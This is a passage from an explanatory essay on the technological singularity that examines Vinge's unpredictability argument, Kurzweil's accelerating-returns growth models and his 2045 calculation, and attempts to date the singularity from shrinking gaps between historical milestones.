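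Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, but that the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind. His claim that this world is unknowable also has to rest on strong superhumanity. A fast human mind would reach conclusions that people could have reached themselves with enough time, and it could explain them to anyone patient enough to listen. A novelist can write such a character by spending a week on a reply that the character gives at once. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* calls the rule that fictional characters cannot be smarter than their author Vinge's Law. Because speed is an exception to this rule, Campbell's objection applies fully only to a mind with an advantage that extra time cannot make up for.

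It is less certain that such minds are possible than the dog comparison suggests. Critics who debated Vinge's claims online in 1998 pointed out that dogs lack language and abstract thought, so nobody can explain algebra to a dog at any speed. People can use language and mathematics to describe things far outside their experience, such as the behaviour of electrons, and groups of people run systems that no member fully understands. There may be no step above human minds as large as the one from dogs to humans. But an explanation that people could follow in principle could still take longer than a human life to follow.

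Weak superhumanity might also lead to the strong kind. Vinge granted that a dog's mind might achieve something if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up. Fast human-level minds would have thousands of years of thinking time to work out the rewiring. The hundred million copies of a human-level system in Google DeepMind's study would start out as weak superhumanity, with an advantage in numbers as well as speed.

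### Amplified people and merged selves

Much of the essay concerns *intelligence amplification*, Vinge's term for raising human abilities with computers and networks. He thought this was very likely an easier way to reach superhumanity than AI, because the hardest problems of building a mind are already solved in human beings. He estimated that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get the maximum score on any written intelligence test.

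Vinge proposed projects that ordinary computer science departments could take up, including teams of artists and programs, chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, and devices that let people use a network without sitting in one spot. He thought the internet was progressing fastest and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else." He also considered direct links to the brain. Even a hundred bits per second would help stroke victims who could otherwise communicate only by choosing from menus. The optic nerve could carry about a million bits per second, but using it would require knowing precisely how vision works and placing electrodes very exactly. Because adding such a link to a fully formed brain looked so hard, he suggested experiments in which an animal's brain would develop around the link, starting in the embryo.

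Vinge was right about portable devices. He also seems to have been right about the importance of the internet, though partly for a different reason, since it supplied much of the text AI systems learn from. But AI has so far been the faster route to superhuman intelligence. In 1998 Garry Kasparov played a chess match in which both players used computers, and for some years afterwards a good player with a program could beat the program alone. Then the programs became so strong that the human partner had little to add. The same could happen to teams in other fields, because computers improve much faster than people.

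Vinge had hoped that amplification would be the safer approach, but ended up unsure. One of his readers told him that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite." People have evolved to treat competition as deadly, Vinge added, so a mind built from scratch might be more benign than an amplified human. Kurzweil, who expects people to merge with their machines, is more hopeful about amplification.

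Even the best outcome, in which people become their own successors and live as long as they like, troubled Vinge. He thought a mind that never grew would, after a few thousand years, look more like a repeating tape loop than a person, while one that kept growing would eventually have little in common with the person it had been. He also expected superhuman minds to exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows. They could copy and merge parts of themselves, and a self could grow or shrink to fit the problem at hand.

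He concluded that the new era would not fit "the classical frame of good and evil", which assumes separate, unchanging minds that communicate slowly. Blame is the clearest example of the difficulty. Suppose a woman splits into ten copies that live apart for a year and then merge, and one copy commits a murder during that year. Punishing the merged person would also punish nine innocent copies, but letting her go would free the murderer. Voting and property raise similar problems because they also depend on counting people.

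Other parts of ethics depend less on where one mind ends and another begins. Pain, for example, is presumably still bad if it is unclear how many people are feeling it. Vinge thought that some ethical notions would still apply, and mentioned Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which he paraphrased as treating your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Another possibility was to distinguish oneself from others by how fast the two can communicate. He had earlier described human-level minds serving as components of larger ones, so single-mindedly dedicated to their tasks that people today would consider them mentally ill. He plainly judged that prospect bad within the old ethical frame.

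### Whether smarter means unpredictable

Vinge's strongest wording comes from a 1995 interview with *Wired*, kept in Elon University's archive of predictions, where he said that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point." Yudkowsky illustrated the argument for this view with Deep Blue in his essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. By this argument, anyone who could predict the computer's moves could play chess as well as it does, so nobody can predict anything about a future that smarter minds create.

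The conclusion does not follow, because a weak player facing Deep Blue can be almost certain of losing without knowing what it will do on move twenty. As the opponent gets better, the player becomes less sure of its moves but more sure of the result. Arbital calls this state *Vingean uncertainty*.

Arbital makes the point precise with a thought experiment. In each position, the weak player gives a probability to every move that Deep Blue might make. If there are twenty legal moves and the player knows nothing more, each gets 5%. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. On any single turn, the player gives the same probabilities to both machines' moves, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a good chance against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move that looked unlikely, it has probably found something good and the player's prospects get worse,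 whereas the same surprise from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to foresee its moves, but they still knew that it was trying to win and that it was good at winning. As Arbital notes, an AI that designs its own successor would be in the same position. It would have to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor would do.

Deep Blue is also a case of weak superhumanity, so it is limited evidence about Vinge's claim. It examined about 200 million positions a second. A person doing the same calculations on paper, at one position a second, would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its thinking, but would arrive at the same move. After a game, grandmasters could usually explain why its moves were good. Speed alone can therefore make a machine's actions unpredictable in practice. The chess case leaves open whether there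 are minds whose actions would still make no sense to us afterwards.

Chess is also unusually well defined. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a novice cannot think of all the strategies a chess program might use, but knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. Outside chess, nobody has a full list of the legal moves, and there is no agreed way to win. One can safely predict that a powerful enough mind will get what it wants, but someone who does not know what it wants learns almost nothing from this about what the world will look like.

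Even then, people would still know some things. Arbital gives the example of an engineer who finds superconducting cables in a huge alien machine. The engineer could conclude that the machine's builders wanted to move electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. In very simple closed games, such as noughts and crosses, people already know the best play, so a superhuman opponent would be no harder to predict than a person who plays well.

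Vinge's own reply in the 1998 debate is the best defense of his position. He claimed only that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would lead to kinds of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past." He added that this left the form of the post-human world wide open, and that he liked speculation about it. The economist Robin Hanson, one of his main critics in the debate, was largely satisfied. He wrote that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though Vinge still liked to use the word, and that it was hard to object much to the new description.

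The restated claim is about understanding rather than prediction, so the chess case does not count against it. It also fits better with the rest of the essay. If nothing beyond the singularity were knowable, Vinge would have had no reason to care where people push the avalanche.

Vinge did not keep to the milder wording. In 2007 he called events after the singularity "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm." But the milder version is the one worth defending, and on that version how far ahead people can predict depends on the question. They can probably say that a superintelligence will not travel faster than light, and perhaps that it will gather energy. They are much less likely to foresee what its cities will look like or what its inhabitants will quarrel about, which a novelist has to know.

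### Signs of approach

Vinge listed symptoms that people should notice as the singularity approached. Automation would take over higher and higher jobs, leaving the truly productive work to an ever smaller elite. Radical ideas would become commonplace faster. When he began writing, a new idea seemed to take decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months, though he admitted that his imagination might be weakening with age. Other creative people would run into the wall that science-fiction writers had already met. Talk of the singularity would become ordinary, yet the event might still come as a great surprise.

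In 2026 the clearest match is in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, by working with unreleased Claude models. This fits Vinge's picture of a shrinking elite quite well, since most mathematicians do not have those models, but it is weak evidence about jobs in general.

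A month earlier, on 6 October, OpenAI had released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the problems are fully solved and another 27% are solved in special cases. It very roughly estimates the average cost of a result at $100 to $1,000. Only about a fifth of the results are counterexamples. Most prove or disprove a general statement, and 42% come with a complete proof that a computer can check. Five years earlier, AI systems had struggled with primary school word problems.

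One of the papers proved part of the Riemann hypothesis, which is that the nontrivial zeros of a certain function all lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. Until then, mathematicians had been able to exclude zeros only from a thin, narrowing slice at the strip's edge. The AI proved that there are none in the outer eighth of the strip on either side. Tim Santens, one of the mathematicians who contributed to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought such a result "complete science fiction." This is close to what Vinge meant by the wall, except that here the specialists had ruled out a result that was about to happen, and recognised the limit of their foresight only afterwards.

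The results look more like weak superhumanity than strong. Roman Sauer, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, recognised one of his favourite tricks in the solutions to two very different problems. The trick replaces one geometrical object with another from a different field. Leech and colleagues note that the paper on the zeros describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. A mathematician with unlimited time and a command of every field might have found these proofs. Supporting Vinge's claim about strong superhumanity would require a proof that experts can check line by line but still cannot understand after years of trying.

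Even so, understanding has become the slow part. Vinge expected progress to produce "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed" only if superhuman minds failed to arrive. Mathematics now has such a glut because machines became superhuman at finding proofs before people had time to read them. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 solutions could do many new things with them, some practical. He wants to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, but sees that people could instead leave both the understanding and the applications to AI.

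### Signs of failure

Vinge also considered how a singularity might fail to come. In 1993 he thought the sign would be that hardware stopped improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate its increasingly complex design. Machines would be powerful, but none would ever "wake up". In a talk for the Long Now Foundation, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) still considered the singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. He thought one plausible reason for failure was that people might never learn to write the software. He called the period that would follow the "Age of Failed Dreams" and gave it symptoms specific enough to check.

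| Symptom of failure in the 2007 talk | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Only software engineers can create software | AI writes much of the code at the leading AI companies |
| Projects that try to exploit more powerful hardware fail spectacularly | Companies have built better AI by training it on more powerful hardware |
| Demand for advanced hardware falls, so manufacturers slow down | AI companies want more advanced chips than they can get |
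| Very large databases exist, but no software can properly exploit them | AI systems learn from very large collections of text |
| Most people are not surprised that strong AI never came | Many mathematicians are shocked by what AI can do |

None of the five symptoms fits, which is strong evidence against the failure Vinge had in mind, but other kinds of failure are possible. AI might stay superhuman in fields where a computer can check the answer and improve slowly everywhere else. Or the returns to research might fall until Good's loop slows down. In either case there would be no runaway, even if all five symptoms were absent.

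The talk also described how a long future without a singularity might look. In one scenario, the great powers return to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, and a single "bad afternoon" could end civilization. In another, a golden age, the population shrinks peacefully, everyone becomes prosperous, and people have thousands of years to catch up on insights they missed when technology was moving too fast. Vinge found a third scenario more plausible than the golden age, a "Wheel of Time" in which civilization repeatedly collapses in disasters and recovers. Nobody knows how severe the collapses would be or how long recovery would take, because humanity has only one history to learn from. Vinge therefore wanted self-sufficient settlements beyond the Earth. They would make it harder for one disaster to kill everyone and, over the centuries, would give people other histories to compare with their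 own.

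## Ray Kurzweil's accelerating returns and merger with machines

Ray Kurzweil expects the singularity in 2045, and expects people to take part in it because they will have merged with their machines by then. In 1974 he started a company whose products recognised printed text and read it aloud, and he later sold speech recognition programs. He found that each slightly more intelligent version sold better than the last, and that customers would not take a version two generations old even for free. His theory of history relies heavily on this kind of competition.

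### S-curves and their successors

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that evolution speeds up in both biology and technology because each stage provides better tools for the next. DNA let life keep a record of designs that worked, and engineers now use computers to design faster computers. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on improving it, which speeds up its progress further.

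A single technology usually follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then leveling off near its limits. Kurzweil accepted that Moore's law is one of these curves and expected it to end by 2019. But when he plotted the computing speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers, he found that growth had continued across five technologies, as engineers switched to a new one when the old one neared its limits. The five were mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

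Suppose each computing technology improves a hundredfold in ten years, then levels off and is replaced by another with the same potential. After five technologies and fifty years, computers are 10 billion times better. This smooth curve depends on successors arriving on time with as much room to improve as their predecessors, and an S-curve guarantees neither. Kurzweil thought the sixth technology would be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, and that it would take over in the 2010s. Nanotube computers did not arrive, but computing still got cheaper, largely through silicon chips designed for graphics and AI. This is some evidence for the law, because the trend continued without the technology he expected to sustain it.

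*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, describes the law of accelerating returns as Kurzweil's proof that the singularity is inevitable. He did call the arrival of superhuman computers "inevitable", but five past handovers from one computing technology to the next do not prove that there will be a sixth.

Kurzweil also applied the law to progress as a whole, whose rate he thought doubles every ten years. Ten doublings multiply the rate by 1,024, so the twenty-first century would bring about a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth. At the rate of the year 2000, that is about 15,000 years of progress, close to his figure of 20,000. The arithmetic is fine, but progress in general has no unit of measurement, so the doubling time rests on his judgement of how much the railway mattered compared with the web.

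In *Reinventing humanity*, an article for *The Futurist*, Kurzweil (2006) wrote that the world would make 20 years' worth of progress in 14 years, and then the same again in seven. *Appendix L* continues this as a series of ever faster doublings and calls the result absurd. If the intervals halved each time, they would add up to 28 years (14 + 7 + 3.5 and so on), and progress would become infinite in 2028. But a rate of progress that doubles every ten years gives intervals of about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. Although these intervals keep getting shorter, their sum grows without limit, so there is no date at which progress becomes infinite.

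### Two growth equations

Kurzweil derived the growth of computing from two assumptions about W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V, the computing power that a fixed sum buys. The first is that V is proportional to W. The second is that W grows at a rate proportional to V, because people use computers to design computers. Together they give dW/dt = kW, which is ordinary exponential growth.

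Kurzweil's data seemed to show faster than exponential growth, with the doubling time falling from three years before 1950 to two years in the 1950s and 1960s, and to about one year by 2000. He therefore added spending on computers, which also grows exponentially, to his model. The equation becomes dW/dt = k × e^(gt) × W, where g is the growth rate of spending. If W starts at 1, the solution is W = exp[(k/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]. This is a double exponential, in which the growth rate grows exponentially.

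Kurzweil's own last line contains a slip. He raises an exponential to a power proportional to time, which gives an exponent that grows as t², so the growth rate rises only in a straight line. The slip does not affect his forecasts, because the formula he fitted to the twentieth-century machines is a true double exponential:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

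| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 14 months |
| 2050 | 4 × 10^26 | 8 months |
| 2100 | 2 × 10^58 | 4 months |

The formula's values become enormous, but they are finite for every year. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) accepted an estimate that physics limits a one-kilogram computer to about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. The formula passes that figure around 2090.

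The absence of an infinity also depends on Kurzweil's assumption that V is proportional to W, which he himself thought too cautious. He remarked that innovations multiply one another's effects, so V should rise faster than W. If V grows as W to the power 1.1, even the simple model becomes dW/dt = kW^1.1, which gives hyperbolic growth. *singularity as phase transition* (2011) reports tests on six series for storing, transmitting and processing information, most of them going back to the nineteenth century. It rules out a constant growth rate for all six, and finds that a hyperbola fits better than Kurzweil's double exponential more often than not.

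There is still good reason to doubt the hyperbola. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, growth can reach infinity only if the time for each cycle of the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Each cycle of Kurzweil's loop includes designing a chip and building a factory to make it, which takes years.

More recent figures fit neither of the faster curves. Kurzweil reports in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005. That is a doubling every 16 months. The 2001 formula predicts a 220,000-fold gain over the same years, or a doubling every 12 months. He also says that computing became 2.8 billion times cheaper between 1969 and 2016, which works out to a doubling every 18 months. By his own figures, the growth rate has changed little for half a century, so ordinary exponential growth describes the trend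 well.

An exponential curve has no natural place for a singularity, so Kurzweil had to choose a threshold to get a date. In 2024 he wrote that the world had entered "the sharply steepening part of the exponential curve", but every exponential curve seems to bend sharply near the right-hand edge of the graph, wherever that edge is.

### The arithmetic behind 2045

Kurzweil estimated that a computer needs about 10^16 calculations per second to do what a human brain does. For all of humanity, which he counted as ten billion brains, he put the total at 10^26 calculations per second. He compared this total with the computing power the world would add in a year, assuming it spends $1 trillion annually on computers.

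| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10^17 | 10^26 |
| Number of times the world spends $1,000 in a year | 10^9 | 10^9 |
| Computing power added in a year | 10^26 | 10^35 |
| Compared with all human brains | equal | a billion times as much |

The multiplication is correct. Kurzweil chose 2045 as the date of the singularity because he thought a billionfold increase would expand intelligence profoundly, whereas matching human brainpower in the early 2030s would not yet do so. He could as reasonably have chosen a thousandfold or a trillionfold increase. He even allowed that specialised chips and idle computers on the internet might raise the figure for $1,000 to 10^20 in the early 2030s, which would already make a year's new machines a thousand times as powerful as humanity.

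The choice hardly matters on Kurzweil's curve, where computing grows from 10^17 to 10^26 in about 13 years. That requires doubling every five months, so a factor of a thousand takes about four years. But if computing keeps doubling every 16 months, it takes forty years to get from 10^17 to 10^26, which it reaches in the early 2070s. Starting from the more generous 10^20, it gets there around 2060. A factor of a thousand then takes 13 years, so the date also becomes much more sensitive to the choice of threshold and to the estimate for the brain, which Kurzweil thought might be as high as 10^19.

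More spending could make up part of the delay. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. This is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If a dollar buys 1.7 times as much computing power each year, spending has to rise by about half each year to account for the rest of the growth. At that combined pace, the increase from 10^26 to 10^35 would take about 22 years, until the mid-2050s. But spending would have to rise several thousandfold from $1 trillion, to many times the size of the present world economy.

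Kurzweil's calculation for 2045 now gives a later date. But 2045 is still possible, because AI might speed up chip design, and superhuman AI might need far less computing power than Kurzweil assumed.

### What the calculation assumes about software

A billionfold increase in computing power would bring a billionfold increase in intelligence only if someone knew what to calculate. CITP Blog's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* points out that the theory is about how fast machine intelligence grows, whereas most of Kurzweil's data concern the price of computing. Thorstad, the philosopher who criticised Good's argument, cites evidence that exponential gains in hardware have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. If that holds generally, a billionfold increase in computing power, or thirty doublings, would bring thirty equal steps of improvement.

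Kurzweil agreed that hardware was necessary but not sufficient. He expected to get the software by copying the brain. He predicted that scanners would improve exponentially until they could record every connection, and that researchers would work out the method each region uses. As an example he gave Lloyd Watts's computer model of human hearing, which was built from studies of particular types of neuron and could identify and locate sounds. He did not think the methods could be very complicated, because the human genome holds only about a billion bytes, mostly repetition. He estimated that the brain's initial design takes up about 100 million bytes, which was roughly the size of Microsoft Word.

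AI came instead from large artificial neural networks, which copy the brain only loosely. But the history of these networks gives Kurzweil's emphasis on hardware a good deal of support. In 1964 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt told the young Kurzweil that his neural network, the Perceptron, would do much better with more layers. Rosenblatt died in 1971 before he could try it. By Kurzweil's account, networks with many layers needed more computing power than anyone could afford until hardware became cheap enough in the 2010s.

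### The merger

Kurzweil expects AI to pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029, in which judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. In the 2030s, he expects devices in the brain to connect the upper layers of the neocortex, which handle abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. The computers will simulate further layers of neurons, which people will use as they use their own. These layers should add memory and new levels of abstraction. They should also add speed, since neurons work at a few hundred cycles per second and digital circuits at several billion. At first the artificial part of each mind will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and by 2045 many millions of times.

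The hard part of merging with machines is building the devices. In 2005 Kurzweil described nanobots, robots about the size of a blood cell that would travel through the brain's capillaries. The capillary walls keep most substances out of the surrounding tissue. To slip through, a robot would have to be less than 20 nanometres across, which would leave little room for machinery. A larger robot could stay inside the capillary and push a thin arm through the wall. Almost every neuron lies within two or three cell-widths of a capillary, so the arm would need to reach about a twentieth of a millimetre.

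Besides connecting people to computers, these robots could block the signals from the eyes, ears and skin and replace them with those of a virtual world. They could also record what one person senses and feels so that others could experience it. Kurzweil preferred them to implants because they would not require surgery, could be in billions of places at once, and would leave when told to.

Kurzweil expected nanobots in the 2020s, but by late 2026 nobody had put a working one into a human brain, and in his latest book he expects nanotechnology to mature in the 2030s. In a 2006 article, he put the main breakthroughs in nanotechnology around 2025 and human-level AI in 2029, so people would have had the means to merge with machines before the machines overtook them. That order has reversed, and AI is now well ahead of nanotechnology. Kurzweil wrote in the same article that "superintelligence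 by its nature cannot be controlled," and people may have to live alongside it for years without being able to merge with it.

In 2024 Kurzweil said that AI will be an extension of people, not a competitor. That may be true for those who link their brains to AI in time, but human chess players stopped being useful partners for computers once the programs became strong enough. If the artificial part of a mind has thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, the brain does less than a thousandth of the thinking. Kurzweil would still call the whole mind human because human civilization produced it, but it might no longer want what the person wanted.

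### Seeing past the horizon

Vinge thought that superhuman minds would make the future unintelligible to people. Kurzweil also found it hard to see past their arrival when he wrote his first book in the 1980s. But by 2001 he thought that although human brains have only a hundred trillion connections, people can think abstractly enough to say meaningful things about life after the singularity.

Kurzweil's other reply to Vinge is that people who merge with machines will improve along with their world and so always be able to understand it, whereas Vinge imagined people staying as they are while something else becomes superhuman. Merging would let people in 2045 understand their own time, but it does not help anyone in 2026 foresee it. Kurzweil admits that nobody can say with confidence what life will be like after the singularity, which puts his position close to the milder version of Vinge's.

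Kurzweil bases his predictions mainly on his curves, which may not hold once superhuman AI arrives. In 2001 he imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than scientists now. They would improve their own minds until they worked a million times faster, and an hour would bring a century of progress. This is Good's intelligence explosion. Yet Kurzweil leaves 16 years between human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, while several of the forecasts of automated research from late 2026 allow far less. His gap makes sense only if something slow holds the process back, such as building factories or getting safe devices into people's brains.

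### The six epochs

Kurzweil places the singularity in a six-epoch history of the universe. In each epoch, information takes a new form that the previous epoch made possible.

| Epoch | How it holds and processes information |
|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atoms and molecules |
| 2. Life | DNA |
| 3. Brains | Patterns of activity in neurons |
| 4. Technology | Human inventions, from papyrus to hard drives |
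| 5. Merger | Brains joined to computers |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Ordinary matter, rearranged to compute as densely as possible |

Kurzweil places the present at the end of the fourth epoch and says the fifth will begin when AI passes the Turing test. Each epoch is much faster than the one before. Evolution added roughly a cubic inch of brain every 100,000 years, whereas computers double in value for money every 16 months. Other authors have tried to derive a date for the Singularity from lists of evolutionary and technological milestones, but Kurzweil's date of 2045 does not depend on such lists.

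In Kurzweil's sixth epoch, intelligence spreads from Earth at close to the speed of light. He thought it would become powerful enough to overcome gravity and create "the Universe it wants". He expected the expansion to begin within a few centuries of the first computers, so he concluded that humanity is probably the most advanced civilization in the universe. If there were millions of others, many would have started long before us, and we would have noticed them by now. This argument assumes that nearly all civilizations survive and choose to expand. Even near the speed of light, intelligence would take a long time to spread through the universe, since light needs about 100,000 years just to cross our galaxy. Kurzweil hoped that a future intelligence might find a shortcut, but he did not rely on one. José Díez Faixat later gives this last epoch a spiritual reading.

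Waking up suggests consciousness, but Kurzweil is more cautious about that. In 2001 he wrote that no objective test can settle whether something has subjective experience. Scientists can measure behaviour and brain activity, but these only accompany experience. He predicted that people would nevertheless believe machines that claim to be conscious, because the machines would be clever enough to convince them. He called this a political prediction and not a philosophical argument. His theory therefore supports at most a universe full of computation, and by his own account no measurement could show whether any of it was conscious.

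Kurzweil found personal survival equally puzzling. If a machine scanned his brain while he slept and ran an exact copy, the copy would remember his life and insist that it was Ray Kurzweil. But he would still be in bed, and would hardly agree to die because a copy existed. If surgeons instead replaced his neurons a few at a time with artificial ones that worked the same way, he would feel like himself after each operation, and his friends would agree that he was. Yet the result would be the same as if someone had copied his brain and then destroyed it. But the body replaces its own matter all the time, so a person is more like the pattern water makes as it flows around rocks than like a fixed object. Kurzweil left the question open. It matters for the merger because someone whose biological brain dies after decades of connection to the cloud survives only if gradual replacement preserves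 the person.

Kurzweil also wrote that evolution moves towards greater knowledge, intelligence, beauty, creativity and love, and that people have described God as having all of these without limit. He concluded that evolution moves "inexorably toward our conception of God", though it never reaches it. He called freeing the mind from its biological limits an essentially spiritual quest and the goal of our civilization.

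Mathematics gives little support to the idea that exponential growth brings evolution closer to an infinite God. A quantity that grows exentially gets larger but never gets closer to infinity, because the remaining distance is always infinite. Love and beauty also have no unit of measure, so nobody can plot them on the same curve as computing power. Kurzweil insisted that the spiritual language describes where the process ends up and is not a reason to expect it. His forecasts depend on economics, and readers can accept or reject them without sharing his view of God.

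### How his forecasts have done

In 2010 Kurzweil graded 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He judged 115 entirely correct and another 12 essentially correct, or 86% in total. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, organised a more independent test. He split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. They rated fewer than half as true or weakly true. When he repeated the test with the book's predictions for 2019, volunteers rated most of them false or weakly false.

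Much of the difference comes from how generously one reads vague statements, and Kurzweil was grading his own work. None of these scores accounts for how hard a prediction was, so an obvious one counts as much as a daring one. Individual forecasts are more informative. *Ray Kurzweil in 2006* (2018) follows the forecast about reading machines, and the others below come from Kurzweil's 2001 essay.

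| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| A cheap, pocket-sized reading machine for blind people by 2009 | Phone software cost $1,595 in 2008 and $99 in 2014 |
| A supercomputer with the power of a human brain, 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, by 2010 | The fastest machine passed this figure in 2013 |
| Glasses and contact lenses that write images onto the retina by 2010 | Ordinary screens remained the norm |
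| Computers that read and understand text in the 2010s | Language models could do much of this by the early 2020s |
| Life expectancy rising by more than a year every year by 2011 | It rose far more slowly |
| Short, shallow recessions | The recession of 2008 was the worst since the 1930s |

Kurzweil's predictions about computers did well, though they were usually a few years early, and his predictions about health and the economy did badly. *Halfway to the Singularity* finds that he predicts the direction of change better than its timing, because few trends keep the same strength for twenty years. It also finds that he is poor at predicting whether people will accept an invention, and reluctant to admit mistakes. The Foundation for American Innovation's *kurzweilomics revisited* examines his claim that economic growth would make today's debts look like a molehill by 2040. More than half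 the period from 2005 to 2040 has passed, and the debts do not look smaller yet.

Kurzweil's most impressive forecast is human-level AI by 2029, which he has repeated since 1999. In a 2018 survey, AI experts still expected it in about 2060. Kurzweil reports that the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from the 2040s or 2050s to 2029 by May 2022, and later briefly to 2026. As of late 2026, his date is no longer extreme, falling after the AI Futures Project's forecast and before Erdil's. Although other forecasts have moved closer to his 2029 date, this does not support his 2045 date for the Singularity, which depends on a separate calculation and on devices that do not yet exist.

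### Ceilings, complexity and demand

Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, argued in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that nothing in nature grows exponentially for ever, and that apparent exponentials are the early parts of S-curves. The two are very hard to tell apart at that stage. When growth has reached 1% of its eventual ceiling, the S-curve is only about 1% below the exponential, and few historical records are accurate enough to show the difference.

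Kurzweil replies that although each technology has a limit, the succession of technologies won't reach one for a long time, if ever. The laws of physics allow for this. His target of 10^26 calculations per second for $1,000 is a factor of 10^16 below what he thinks a kilogram of matter could do without producing much heat. But engineering or money could impose a lower limit, and we can't tell from a smooth past curve where that limit is.

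In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves raised a different problem. They argued that building software as clever as a person requires a scientific understanding of the mind, and that such understanding does not accelerate on a predictable schedule. The more researchers learn about the brain, the more complicated it turns out to be, a pattern Allen and Greaves called the complexity brake.

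Kurzweil answered that the genome is too small to contain a design of unmanageable complexity, and that software improves quickly too. On one standard planning problem, computers became about 43 million times faster between 1988 and 2003, roughly a thousandfold from better processors and 43,000-fold from better algorithms. The genome argument is weaker because, by his own estimate, the brain becomes more than ten million times as complex through contact with the world, and none of that added complexity is in the genome.

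AI has since avoided the complexity brake, because engineers can train a network to do things that nobody understands well enough to program. But the objection still applies to merging with machines. A device that adds layers to someone's neocortex has to exchange signals with it in a form the brain can use, so its makers need to know a lot about how brains represent thoughts. Allen and Greaves may have been right that the merger will come later than Kurzweil predicted, unless AI can discover how the brain works.

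The economist John Quiggin asks what all the extra computing is worth. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) republishes his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book with the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". He thinks a lot depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how much more of something people buy when its price falls. If computing becomes a thousand times cheaper and the elasticity is 1, people buy a thousand times as much and spend the same as before. With an elasticity of 1.2, their spending rises fourfold, and with 0.8 it falls to a quarter.

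According to Quiggin (2026) in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the elasticity has been close to 1 for decades, so information technology has kept a roughly constant share of the economy. This is a problem for Kurzweil because if people buy a billion times as much computing without spending more of their income on it, the last calculation must be worth far less to them than the first. A billionfold increase in computing power could then change life much less than its size suggests.

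But that record comes from a time when computers mostly helped people do their jobs. If AI can do the jobs itself, it competes for what employers now pay in wages, which is more than half of national income in most rich countries. Quiggin accepts that superintelligent agents would make AI grow fast enough to take over the economy. But he finds it slightly more plausible that AI will transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unchanged, in which case investors will lose most of what they have put into data centres. As evidence, he links to a chart showing that spending on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, has levelled off even though tokens keep getting cheaper.

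## Dates derived from the history of the universe

Kurzweil derives his date of 2045 from the price of computing. Other authors list the major events since the Big Bang or the origin of life, measure the gaps between them, and extrapolate to the date when the gaps vanish. The American historian Henry Adams tried something similar in 1909. According to Díez Faixat's *Integral Singularity*, Adams divided history into a Religious Phase of 90,000 years, a Mechanical Phase of 300, an Electrical Phase of 17 and an Ethereal Phase of 4. The length of each phase in years is roughly the square root of the one before. By one of his calculations the last phase would end in 1921, and by another in 2025.

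### How shrinking gaps give a date

Suppose a historian's first two milestones are 800 years apart, and each later gap is half as long as the one before. The gaps of 800, 400, 200, 100, 50 years and so on add up to 1,600 years. If the first milestone falls in the year 400, the next ones fall in 1200, 1600, 1800, 1900 and 1950. However many follow, none comes after 2000. There is a finite end date whenever the gaps shrink by a constant ratio.

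In this example, the gap after each milestone is half the time left before 2000. The number of milestones per year is therefore 2/(2000 − t), where t is the year, which is hyperbolic growth. The same series looks exponential when measured by milestone instead of by year, because each gap is half the one before. Much of the confusion in this literature comes from mixing up the two descriptions.

Three milestones are enough to calculate an end date, but a small change to one of them can move that date by decades. Milestones at 1200, 1600 and 1800 give an end date of 2000. If the historian dates the third to 1820 instead, the end moves to 2089, and with 1780 it moves to 1927. Serious attempts therefore use much longer lists.

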